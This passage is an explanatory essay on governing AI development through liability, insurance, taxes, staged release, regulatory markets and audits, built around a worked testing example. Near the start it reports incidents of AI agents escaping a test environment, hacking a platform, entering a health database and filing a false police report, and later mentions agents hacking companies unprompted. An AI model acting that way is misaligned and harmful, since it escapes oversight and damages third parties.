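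Recent events make near misses look common. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five developers, lists several incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. In others, agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Victims of such incidents may suffer too little damage for ordinary compensation to justify a lawsuit, so punitive damages would give them a reason to sue.

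American courts also limit punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the near-miss example, the award would have to be fifteen times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's proposal is meant to charge developers for that kind of harm. Many states also require malice or recklessness, which a developer that followed standard practice could deny.

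Weil could reply that the Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused. That argument helps most when the plaintiff was the one in danger. Congress could instead require developers to pay the government a penalty for near misses. This would avoid some of these precedents, but it would work much more like a tax on risk than like a private lawsuit.

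How much AI governance should rely on tort law is disputed. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until governments set up proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for others. Anthropic took a narrower position in a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, favouring liability after an actual catastrophe if the developer had fallen short of best practice. Weil objects that best practice may be inadequate in such a young field, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. Both objections are strong, but they also show how much Weil's case depends on near misses. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as American law does for medicines.

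### How compulsory insurance would work

A government could require developers to insure against harm to others before they release a model. Victims would get paid even if the developer went bankrupt, and the insurer would have its own money at risk. According to the announcement of a 2026 talk at Harvard, Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities.

In the running example, the developer would buy cover for the $1.8 billion of harm to others. If the insurer charges what it expects to pay out, the premium is $180 million for an untested model and $52 million after 7.2 weeks of testing. These premiums equal the Pigouvian tax and lead even the $500 million developer to test for 7.2 weeks.

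This only works if the insurer can see how well the developer has tested. Otherwise it has to charge every developer the same premium, and that premium gives them no reason to test. The developer again weighs $10 million a week against its own $200 million loss, and releases the model untested. Car insurers can set prices from millions of accident records, but an insurer of frontier models would have about five customers and no past catastrophes, so it would depend on the same unreliable tests that regulators use.

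The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power stations while facing unlimited claims. Insurers would offer $60 million of cover. The government added $500 million, and the Act capped total liability at the sum of the two. A government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so the cap was less than a tenth of that.

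Today each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any harm beyond that.

Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the running example, a developer whose total liability was capped at $500 million would do no testing. The shared payment is a better idea to copy. If five developers each worth $500 million had to cover one another's accidents, and one caused the $2 billion accident, the other four would owe about $375 million each. An untested release by one developer would cost the other four $150 million in expected payments, which would give them good reason to insist on testing. Nuclear operators similarly set up their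 own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident.

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialists have begun to insure AI risks. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for losses that a company suffers when its chatbot makes mistakes.

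Cover for the largest developers is much harder to find. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover, though some people familiar with the policy disputed the figure. In November 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a law required $2 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, the law would in effect ban the release. Lawmakers would have to accept the ban, lower the requirement or back the policies with public money, as Congress did in 1957.

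### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks both argue that liability law would work better (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be. Responsibility is harder to assign because both the developer and the customer shape what an agent does.

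Several proposals would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people bring federal claims over defective design or missing warnings. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business using the AI could get a claim against it dismissed if the developer is available and solvent. Under the bill, foreign developers would also have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. In March 2026, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act proposed giving developers and their business customers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

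The agent incidents of 2026 led to more proposals. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable and void contracts that pass the cost to others. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would hold developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

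The SAFE AI Act draft has the broadest liability clause among the major federal safety bills. Hashim and colleagues call its liability regime ambitious because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If an agent broke into hospitals on its own initiative and caused the $2 billion accident, the developer would be liable for the full loss. If attackers told the model to do it, the clause might not apply, because the model would have done what its user intended. Even where the duty to pay was clear, the $577 million cut-off would still apply unless the developer had enough assets or insurance.

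Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that offers a legal shield in exchange for disclosure. Illinois's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from claims over critical harms if they published safety protocols and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In the running example, a developer that met these conditions would again count only its own $200 million loss. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that California's SB 53 left out liability, unlike the vetoed SB 1047.

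The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have let courts order developers to hand over evidence, and in some cases presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hospital whose computers failed could not claim under it. It also covers only products that have reached the market or entered service, which leaves out an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews supporters of a new liability law and raises harm during testing as an open question.

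In the lawsuit that lists the agent incidents, four advocacy groups are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders but not damages. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI has about a 25% chance of going very badly.

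A victory would act as a prohibition, so it would not matter whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe. The case will be hard to win. Private plaintiffs under this law must show they have already lost money or property, but the groups mainly fear future harm. Lawfare identifies this as a general weakness of AI lawsuits, since many of the harms are still only risks. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate.

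### Which harms liability suits

Liability works best for harms that happen often, that victims can trace to a particular company, and that the company can afford.

| Harm | Frequent? | Traceable? | Payable? | Does liability suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Yes | Usually, from chat records | Yes | Yes |
| An agent hacks a company unprompted | Increasingly | If the developer keeps its logs | Usually | Yes, once the law settles whether developer or customer pays |
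| Fake content sways an election | Possibly | Rarely | No clear sum to pay | No |
| Attackers use a model to make a biological weapon | No | With difficulty | No | Only as a supplement to prevention |
| A developer's release makes its rivals hurry | Yes | No | No clear sum to pay | No |

Weil concedes that liability does not work well for harm to elections or for the pressure a developer puts on its rivals. As an example of that pressure, Weil gives Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model, which may have pushed leading companies to hurry by helping their competitors catch up. Nobody could sue Meta if another company's model then caused an accident. Liability also gives developers little reason to pay for safety research that would benefit everyone, because competitors could use the results for free.

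A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a court judgment against it, and a government that builds its own models is often immune from lawsuits. Even where government officials can be sued, Weil expects them to respond more to political pressure than to the cost of liability.

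## Can taxes, subsidies or a market in regulators reward safer development?

Developers pay liability after an accident, when they may have no money left, whereas a tax collects smaller sums beforehand from every developer that creates the risk. In the running example, a Pigouvian tax would work like the insurance premiums described earlier and lead even a developer worth $500 million to test for 7.2 weeks. But the tax office would have to know the chance of an accident to calculate the tax, so real proposals tax something easier to measure.

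### What to tax

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare the main candidates.

| Tax on | What it discourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI services, such as a charge per token | Using AI | Misses most of the computing that goes into training new models |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and using AI | Misses companies that own their data centres |
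| Data centres' electricity and water | All computing | Developers can move their computing elsewhere |
| Unusually high profits | Little | Treats careful and careless companies alike |
| A model's measured risk | Releasing dangerous models | Nobody can measure the risk well |

Only a tax on measured risk gives the developer in the running example a reason to test. The other taxes would be no lower if it tested for seven weeks than if it didn't test at all. A tax on computing could even discourage testing, because tests use computing too.

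Faivre and Cen suggest a compromise: a company would pay less tax if its models did well on public safety benchmarks. If only a properly tested model could pass, an exemption worth more than $58 million would persuade the developer in the example to test for 7.2 weeks. But if the developer could train the model to pass the benchmark for $5 million, it would do that instead, and outsiders would still face $180 million in expected harm. Faivre and Cen warn of this kind of gaming. They also think some harms, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be unsuitable for taxation, because taxing them implies that some violations are acceptable.

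The AI taxes that American politicians have put forward have aims other than safer development. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, on large AI companies. Neither tax depends on how carefully a company tests its models.

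Even a crude tax can pay for good inspectors. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 budget. If developers released twenty major models a year and each cost $140 million to train, a 1% levy on training costs would raise $28 million. The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois already require large developers to pay assessments that help fund the laws' administration (Cooley 2026). Taxes also have a political advantage in the United States. Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while the Senate's rules would probably keep a testing requirement out of a reconciliation bill.

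### A cap that was too loose

A government can also put a price on an activity by limiting its total amount and letting companies trade permits for it. In 1994 the air-quality authority for the Los Angeles area started such a market, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM). The authority gave hundreds of power stations and factories free permits to emit nitrogen and sulphur oxides, and issued fewer permits each year. A plant that polluted less than its permits allowed could sell the rest. The authority aimed to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 70% by 2003, more cheaply than under the command-and-control rules that the market replaced.

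For the first two years, the permits exceeded emissions by roughly 40 to 60%. The authority had left room for the region to recover from a recession, but the economy grew by only about 13%, too little to use up the surplus. Few plants needed to buy permits, so a plant that cut its pollution could earn little by selling its spare ones. Emissions fell more slowly than they had under the old rules. Permits became valuable only as the cap tightened. In 2005, permits for 2004 sold for about $1,200 a ton, while permits for 2010 sold for about $10,000.

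A market in permits for training compute could fail in the same way. Suppose five developers each plan to use 4 × 10^26 operations next year, but the government relies on their inflated forecasts and issues permits for 3 × 10^27. That is 50% more than they need, so the permits are worth almost nothing. Even a well-chosen cap would soon be too loose to limit what models can do, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability.

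A tax that is too low fails less badly. If the tax office in the running example charged the developer for only half the external harm, the developer would still test for 3.7 weeks.

### Developers who think their models are safe

Even a correctly set charge may fail if the developer doesn't believe in the risk. AI researchers disagree sharply about the risk. The Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the award, consider such fears overblown.

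Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model how taxes work when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its AI system will do, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. They consider a tax on the harm that actually occurs, which works like full liability, and a tax on the harm that the regulator expects.

If everyone shares the same beliefs, the tax on actual harm leads the developer to do what is best for society. But an optimistic developer expects to pay less. Suppose the developer in the running example puts the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10%. It must still pay the full $2 billion if an accident happens, but it expects to lose only $20 million, and it expects the first week of testing to reduce that loss by less than $3.5 million. Since a week of testing costs $10 million, it does none, just as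 it would with no tax. A developer that puts the risk at 5% tests for 3.2 weeks, and any developer that puts it below about 2.9% does no testing.

Multiplying the charge by ten would correct the incentive of the developer who puts the risk at 1%. But a developer with the right estimate would then face a $20 billion charge and test for more than 20 weeks. The total expected cost to society would be about $210 million, more than the $200 million cost of releasing the model untested. To set the right charge, the regulator would have to know which estimate each developer held.

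A tax on expected harm avoids most of this problem, because the regulator uses its own estimate. The optimistic developer would face the correct tax of 180 × 2^(−t/4), but would still underestimate its own share of the damage, expecting to lose $2 million instead of $20 million. It would therefore test for 6.6 weeks instead of 7.2. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists up to $18 million more, and every developer would then claim to be worried in order to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that no simple tax on each user achieves the best outcome when beliefs are hidden. In the running example, though, the remaining error costs society only about $0.3 million. A far bigger obstacle is that the regulator doesn't know the true risk.

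### A trial before full release

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator compares the benefit of one more user with the harm it expects that user's access to cause. If the benefit is at least as large, the developer may release the model to everyone immediately. Otherwise, the developer may offer it only to a limited number of people. After seeing the results of this trial, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

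Suppose the untested model in the running example would bring society $100 million in benefits. The regulator expects $200 million in harm, so it refuses full release. The developer that believes the risk is 1% expects only $20 million in harm and would release the model to everyone, even if it had to pay for all the damage.

A trial with a share s of the users has an expected net cost of $100 million × s. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, so a trial that settles the matter is worth $90 million on average. A larger trial is more likely to settle it. If a quarter of the users would always be enough, and a smaller trial works with probability (s / 0.25)^0.1, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

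90 × (s / 0.25)^0.1 − 100s.

This is highest when s is about 8%. The trial then gives a conclusive result 89% of the time, and the expected gain is $72 million. If the result is inconclusive, the regulator keeps the model off the market.

The regulator can set this limit without knowing what the developer believes. Any developer that is more optimistic than the regulator, or that ignores harm to outsiders, wants a trial larger than 8%, so it goes up to the limit. The rule also works for a developer that couldn't pay damages, since it doesn't rely on payments.

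Such trials already exist. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have copied it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of a developer limiting access in order to learn about risks.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, the rule holds back a useful AI model. They also assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This may be true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a single person in a small trial could use an AI model to make a virus. If the developer can't withdraw the AI model, for instance because it has published it for anyone to run, the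 rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid release.

The rule also takes the model as given. In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel its system would be, with more novelty bringing more uncertainty about harm. They found that approval alone was not enough, because developers would still build systems that were too risky. Compulsory testing and liability together came close to the best outcome, even when a developer's payments could not exceed its revenue. The test showed the developer what harm its system would do, and it would withdraw a dangerous system rather than lose all its revenue. But that version assumed everyone held the same beliefs about the risk, and an optimistic developer could still discount a test that left room for doubt.

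### Paying developers to be careful

Governments can also subsidize testing. As calculated earlier, a subsidy of $9 million per week of testing would lead the developer to test for 7.2 weeks. This would cost the public about $65 million and spare outsiders about $128 million in expected harm.

Unlike taxes, subsidies make it more profitable to release models. Suppose a model would earn $15 million. Without a subsidy, the developer abandons it because its own expected loss from an accident is $20 million. With the subsidy, testing and the remaining risk cost the developer $13 million, so it releases the model and leaves outsiders with $52 million in expected harm.

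Grants for safety research could make testing more effective for everyone. If new tests halved the risk every two weeks instead of every four, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would test for 5.6 weeks, and the total cost to society would fall from $129 million to $85 million. A developer that counted only its own losses wouldn't use the new tests, because a week of testing would cost $10 million and save it at most $7 million. Research grants therefore do much more good alongside a tax or a rule than alone. Britain's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The papers that such grants produce are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether the grants make developers take more care.

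Prizes work well when judges can easily recognise success. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, awarded $8.5 million to three teams in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers planted and repaired 43. A prize for preventing disasters would be harder to judge, because no judge could count the disasters that a careful developer had prevented.

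Government procurement may be the strongest reward available. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The developer in the example would accept 7.2 weeks of testing as a condition of such a contract if it brought in more than $58 million in profit. But the American government has used its buying power for other purposes. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that wanted government business could have concluded from this dispute that it should have fewer safeguards.

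### A market in regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose using competition to improve oversight itself. They argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving the details to industry lets companies make choices that belong to voters. A technical standard on bias in AI, for example, uses statistical measures for something courts normally judge case by case. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would regulate.

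Their system would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private companies apply for licences to act as regulators and must show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. AI developers must buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, which sets requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
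4. The government audits the regulators and sets rules to keep competition between them honest.

Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A government could instead write the tests itself, as China has done. Its technical standard calls for at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, and requires it to refuse at least 95% of them. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is unknown.

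The proposal suits frequent harms, because the government can compare regulators' results. It is much harder to apply to rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator makes its clients test until the chance of an accident is 2.9% per release, and a lax one allows 10%. After ten releases under each regulator, the lax one still has a 35% chance of a perfect record and the good one has a 25% chance of at least one accident, so the government could easily license the wrong one.

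Payment matters too, since developers would prefer a regulator that never finds anything. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which regulators choose whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see this choice before deciding how safely to behave. Some companies take care only when their regulator is good. Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1 unit per company, a lax regulator detects nothing, and the government has 3 units to spend for each company. If every company behaves well only under a good regulator, the results are:

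| Government payment | Good regulator's profit | Lax regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to every regulator | 2 | 3 |
| 3 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the government finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company | 2 | 0 |

Bova and colleagues use the term "bounty" for paying regulators when they catch companies misbehaving. A good regulator loses money under this seemingly efficient scheme because it deters its clients from misbehaving and so catches nobody. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators for keeping companies safe as well as for catching misbehavior.

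Vigilant incentives depend on the government discovering mistakes. The table assumes it finds them all. If it finds only a quarter, a lax regulator earns 2.25 on average, more than a good one, and the payment has to rise above 4 to make good detection worthwhile. The government could find mistakes without waiting for accidents by giving regulators models in which it has planted hidden dangers, much as DARPA planted flaws in software. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a similar arrangement, in which they were paid centrally and their measurements were repeated.

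Bova and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a regulatory market balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. They advise against very generous payments unless the possible harm to outsiders is large, because such payments would lead regulators to slow down companies whose models pose little risk.

Some American states have adopted parts of the idea. Illinois became the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under a law signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty follows later (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The auditors check whether developers comply with the law, rather than competing to achieve a result set by the government. Because developers hire their own auditors,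 they may pick undemanding ones.

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan in that the state will designate the verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says these organisations must meet requirements for expertise, methods and independence. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can stay out. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill creating a public registry of AI auditors. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that laws like SB 813 go out of date almost immediately. However, verifiers can change their methods without waiting for a new law.

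### A choice between audits and liability

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer, like Guerreiro and colleagues, starts from the problem that a regulator often can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct. He proposes letting developers reveal their risk by choosing between two sets of rules. According to a summary of his article on aritang, a personal website, a company can get lighter regulation by opening itself completely to a certified auditor, or it can keep its secrets and be strictly liable, with penalties that match the full cost to society.

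Suppose an audit costs $5 million and detects 80% of concealed dangers, and a developer caught concealing one is fined $300 million. A developer whose model has a 0.5% chance of an accident expects to lose $6 million under the audit and $10 million under liability, so it chooses the audit. The developer in the running example, with its 10% risk, would expect to lose $265 million if it released the model untested under the audit. Under liability it would test for 7.2 weeks and expect to lose $129 million, so it chooses liability. The regulator can therefore tell from their choices which developer is dangerous.

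The sorting fails if the auditor's chance of finding the danger falls below about 35%, because the risky developer then also chooses the audit and releases its model untested. The liability track also does little to restrain a developer without enough assets to pay damages.

A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe will also choose the audit, so catching the mistake then depends entirely on the auditor. According to aritang's summary, some companies, such as start-ups still learning how their own systems behave, don't know how risky they are. Fryer's menu can reveal what a developer knows, but for a new kind of model, a trial may be the only way to find out what neither the developer nor the regulator knows.

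## Can law change what developers want?

Taxes, audits and liability change what a developer pays, but not what it cares about. In the running example, w is the weight that the people in charge give to harm to others. With no tax or liability, the developer minimises

10t + (20 + 180w) × 2^(−t/4).

Testing is worth starting only if 20 + 180w exceeds 57.7, so a developer with w below about 0.21 does none.

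| w | Weeks of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm to outsiders ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 180 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 180 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.8% | 140 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.2% | 94 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 3.7% | 67 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.9% | 52 |

Here, a developer that cares a fifth as much about a stranger's loss as about its own behaves the same as one that doesn't care at all. Stronger concern can work where financial incentives fail. A developer worth $500 million does no testing under strict liability, but it tests for 7.2 weeks if it cares equally about both losses (w = 1), because its concern isn't limited by its assets. Concern doesn't correct optimism, so even at w = 1, a developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10% does no testing.

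Legal scholars disagree about whether a law can raise w at all.

### The case that it can

Dau-Schmidt argues, drawing partly on his experience of raising two sons, that criminal punishment changes people's tastes much as parents do. An authority that people trust tells them that some conduct is bad, not just penalized, and reinforces the message with punishment, reward and explanation, for instance by asking offenders to imagine themselves in the victim's place. Punishment also teaches bystanders. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that most people abstain from murder because it horrifies them, and that it horrifies them partly because the state hangs murderers. The method depends on trust, so it would work poorly on a developer that regards its regulator as ignorant or hostile.

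Criminal law usually requires intent, which supports this account. Someone who takes another person's coat by mistake is not a thief, whereas a Pigouvian tax would charge the same for a given harm whether or not anyone meant it. Requiring intent makes sense if punishment is meant to correct bad values, because a person who takes the wrong coat by accident has none to correct. Shavell and another legal economist, Richard Posner, explain the requirement differently. They argue that people who intend harm are more likely to cause it and to have planned their escape, so they should face a higher penalty even if the penalty is not meant to change their values.

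*Does the Law Change Preferences?* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2021) recounts similar claims by other scholars about law in general. Cass Sunstein argues that laws express values, and that people whose preferences a law has changed will not look for ways around it. Robert Cooter argues that because employers and business partners prefer to deal with honest people, someone without scruples can gain by acquiring some, which he calls "Pareto self-improvement".

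### Wants or beliefs?

Arlen and Kornhauser accept that laws change behaviour in these ways, but deny that they change preferences. A person ranks options by weighing criteria such as income, safety or the welfare of others. A law changes that person's preferences only if it changes the criteria or how much each counts. In the running example, it would have to change w.

Arlen and Kornhauser examine three mechanisms. The first is that a law can lead people to believe that some conduct does serious harm. Suppose two AI developers both put the chance of an accident at 1%. One gives some weight to harm to others (w = 0.5), the other gives none (w = 0), and neither tests. Parliament then makes untested release a crime. Neither developer expects to get caught, but both conclude that legislators had good reason and raise their estimates to 10%. The first developer now tests for 3.7 weeks, while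 the second still doesn't test because it doesn't care about the people at risk. Arlen and Kornhauser make this point with two invented businesswomen who are each considering a bribe. The law persuades both that bribery does harm, but only the one who already cared about others refuses to pay.

A law can also mark conduct as a breach of a social or moral norm. Developers would take a tax on untested release as a sign that it does harm, and a prohibition as a sign that a decent company does not do it. People who break norms may feel guilt, because they have let themselves down, or shame, because they have disappointed others, but these feelings affect only people who already want to be decent or to look decent.

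Cooter's self-improvement mechanism comes closest to changing what developers want. It assumes that people can see each other's real character, so the only way to seem honest is to become honest. Arlen and Kornhauser think this assumption is unrealistic. Business partners see only some of a person's conduct, not their character. A developer that wanted to attract safety-minded engineers could test its public models thoroughly but do little testing of the models it used only in-house.

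If a law really raised w, the government could cut back on inspectors, because developers would take care even when unobserved. But a law that works through beliefs and reputation still needs inspectors, because people don't take a condemnation seriously when the authorities never act on it, and a developer loses its reputation only if somebody finds out. American seat-belt use shows how hard it is to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs. Although the police rarely caught offenders, use rose from 10% to more than 50% after states required belts, which looks like a change in values. It then rose to 85% after states advertised the legal and personal risks of not wearing one, which looks more like a change in beliefs.

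Much of the dispute depends on a strict definition of "preference". In ordinary speech, people who come to feel guilty about something they used to do happily have changed what they want. A regulator needs to know whether the new behaviour would last if inspections stopped, and it may last if people's beliefs have changed, even if their preferences, strictly defined, have not. Arlen and Kornhauser also accept that law can change values slowly. Children who grew up under well-enforced civil rights laws had more friends of other races and may have become more tolerant than their parents. A law passed now could similarly shape today's students, but it would come too late to shape the founders of today's AI companies.

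*Shaping Preferences with Pigouvian Taxes* (Lucas, 2024) argues, more optimistically, that even a tax can change tastes. A carbon tax might push drivers onto trains, and after enough journeys some of them would prefer the train. Similarly, if a tax led a developer to test all its models over several years, the developer would build up a testing team, tools and habits, and might keep them even after the tax ended. Lucas cites the change in attitudes to smoking and seat belts as evidence. But governments changed those attitudes with bans and public campaigns as well as taxes, so neither case shows the effect of a tax alone.

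### When a fine replaces a duty

Penalties can also weaken the motives they are supposed to support, an effect known as crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, who studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay with them. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. Late arrivals per centre per week averaged:

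| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that fined parents | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One reading is that parents saw the fine as payment for extra time and no longer felt guilty about taking it. Gneezy and Rustichini develop another explanation, which depends only on what parents believed the consequences of lateness would be. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. A published maximum penalty, such as the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53, could similarly reassure an AI developer that had feared worse.

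Fines for late parents have also worked as intended. In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, and justified the fine by the burden on staff, not by the cost, which was only about €9,000 a year. The mayor told the council about a parent who arrived an hour late after going shopping. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next, so it can't show which of these features mattered or rule out another cause.

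In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tested the Haifa result with surveys about day care and taxes. According to the abstract, fines reduced the bad behaviour respondents reported, with very little sign of crowding out, and respondents returned to their earlier behaviour once the fine ended. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because nearly everyone expects a fine to deter, and respondents may have described what seemed sensible instead of what they would do.

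Deschamps and Pénin review research on when payments backfire. In studies of students in the 1970s, moderate payments reduced the amount of blood they offered to give, while larger payments increased it again. Some Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when researchers offered them compensation. In laboratory games, penalties damaged cooperation most among players who had initially trusted one another. But payments can strengthen a moral motive if people see them as recognition. Fines seem more likely than rewards to undermine such a motive.

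In the running example, a small fine would increase the expected harm if it crowded out the developer's concern. Suppose a developer with w at 0.5 voluntarily tests for 3.7 weeks, and the government introduces an expected penalty of $20 million for testing less than 7.2 weeks. If the developer's concern survives, it tests for the full 7.2 weeks, since an expected penalty of about $9 million would have been enough to persuade it. If it comes to see the penalty as the price of an untested release, w falls to 0 and it stops testing. The expected harm to outsiders then rises from $94 million to $180 million, while the government collects an expected $20 million. An expected penalty above $58 million would avoid this, because full testing would then be cheaper even for a developer with no concern left.

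This is also why Dau-Schmidt treats incentives and values as complements. Incentives take fewer resources to provide when people already roughly want to behave well, and if a society relied on values alone, people would still misbehave whenever the temptation was large enough.

### Does a code of ethics change what engineers do?

Professional codes are the most familiar attempt to shape engineers' values directly. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to decide what to do in 11 situations. They told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on the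 ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

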